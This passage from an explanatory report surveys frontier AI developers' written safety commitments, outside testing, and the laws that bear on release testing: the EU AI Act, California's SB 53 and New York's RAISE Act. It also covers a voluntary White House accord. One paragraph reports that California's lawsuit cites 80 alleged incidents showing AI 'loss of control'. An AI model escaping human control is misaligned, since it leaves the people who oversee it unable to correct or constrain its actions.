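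Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, but a company may do more or less than it has written down. Smaller developers may find it easier to promise strict audits, because they face less pressure to carry them out. The scoring involved judgement, though the researchers published the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores. A company that adopted the best governance commitment among the 12 would score 75%, so a lack of workable ideas can't explain all the low scores.

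Written promises can also weaken. In its February 2025 framework, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the August version, it dropped that commitment and said only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Anthropic, by contrast, has strengthened its commitment on publication. Its October 2026 terms with METR rule out a veto over findings, which none of the 12 frameworks had done.

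### What the law requires

The laws that bear most directly on release testing differ in whom they reach.

| Rules | Who they reach | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that supply or use AI for purposes such as hiring or credit scoring | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models | 2 August 2025 |
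| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closest to requiring a gate. Article 9 requires the supplier to test a system against preset measures and thresholds before putting it on the market. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. Under Articles 19 and 26, suppliers and the companies that use the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The EU postponed these duties in 2026, so they did not yet apply that December.

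Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with deliberate attacks, and to reduce serious risks. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the act's code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must then give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. According to NPR, the act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it.

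California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, although Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as a violation. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so the fines could discourage companies from making specific promises. OpenAI (2026) lists SB 53 and the EU code among the rules its Frontier Governance Framework addresses.

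New York's law will also require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois's SB 315 may also apply to frontier developers.

Of these rules, usually only those for high-risk systems could apply to a company that builds an agent on someone else's model. They would cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but probably not one that handles refunds for a shop. The shop must still follow other laws, such as those on consumer rights and personal data, and an auditor may need its gate records to find out what an agent told a customer.

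Courts can also act as an outside check. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations. A lawsuit usually comes after the damage, but a court can order a company to hand over records that an invited evaluator could only request.

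OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and a company that ignored it would not be breaking the law. OpenAI cites the accord as a reason for its November assessments, so it may already have had some effect.
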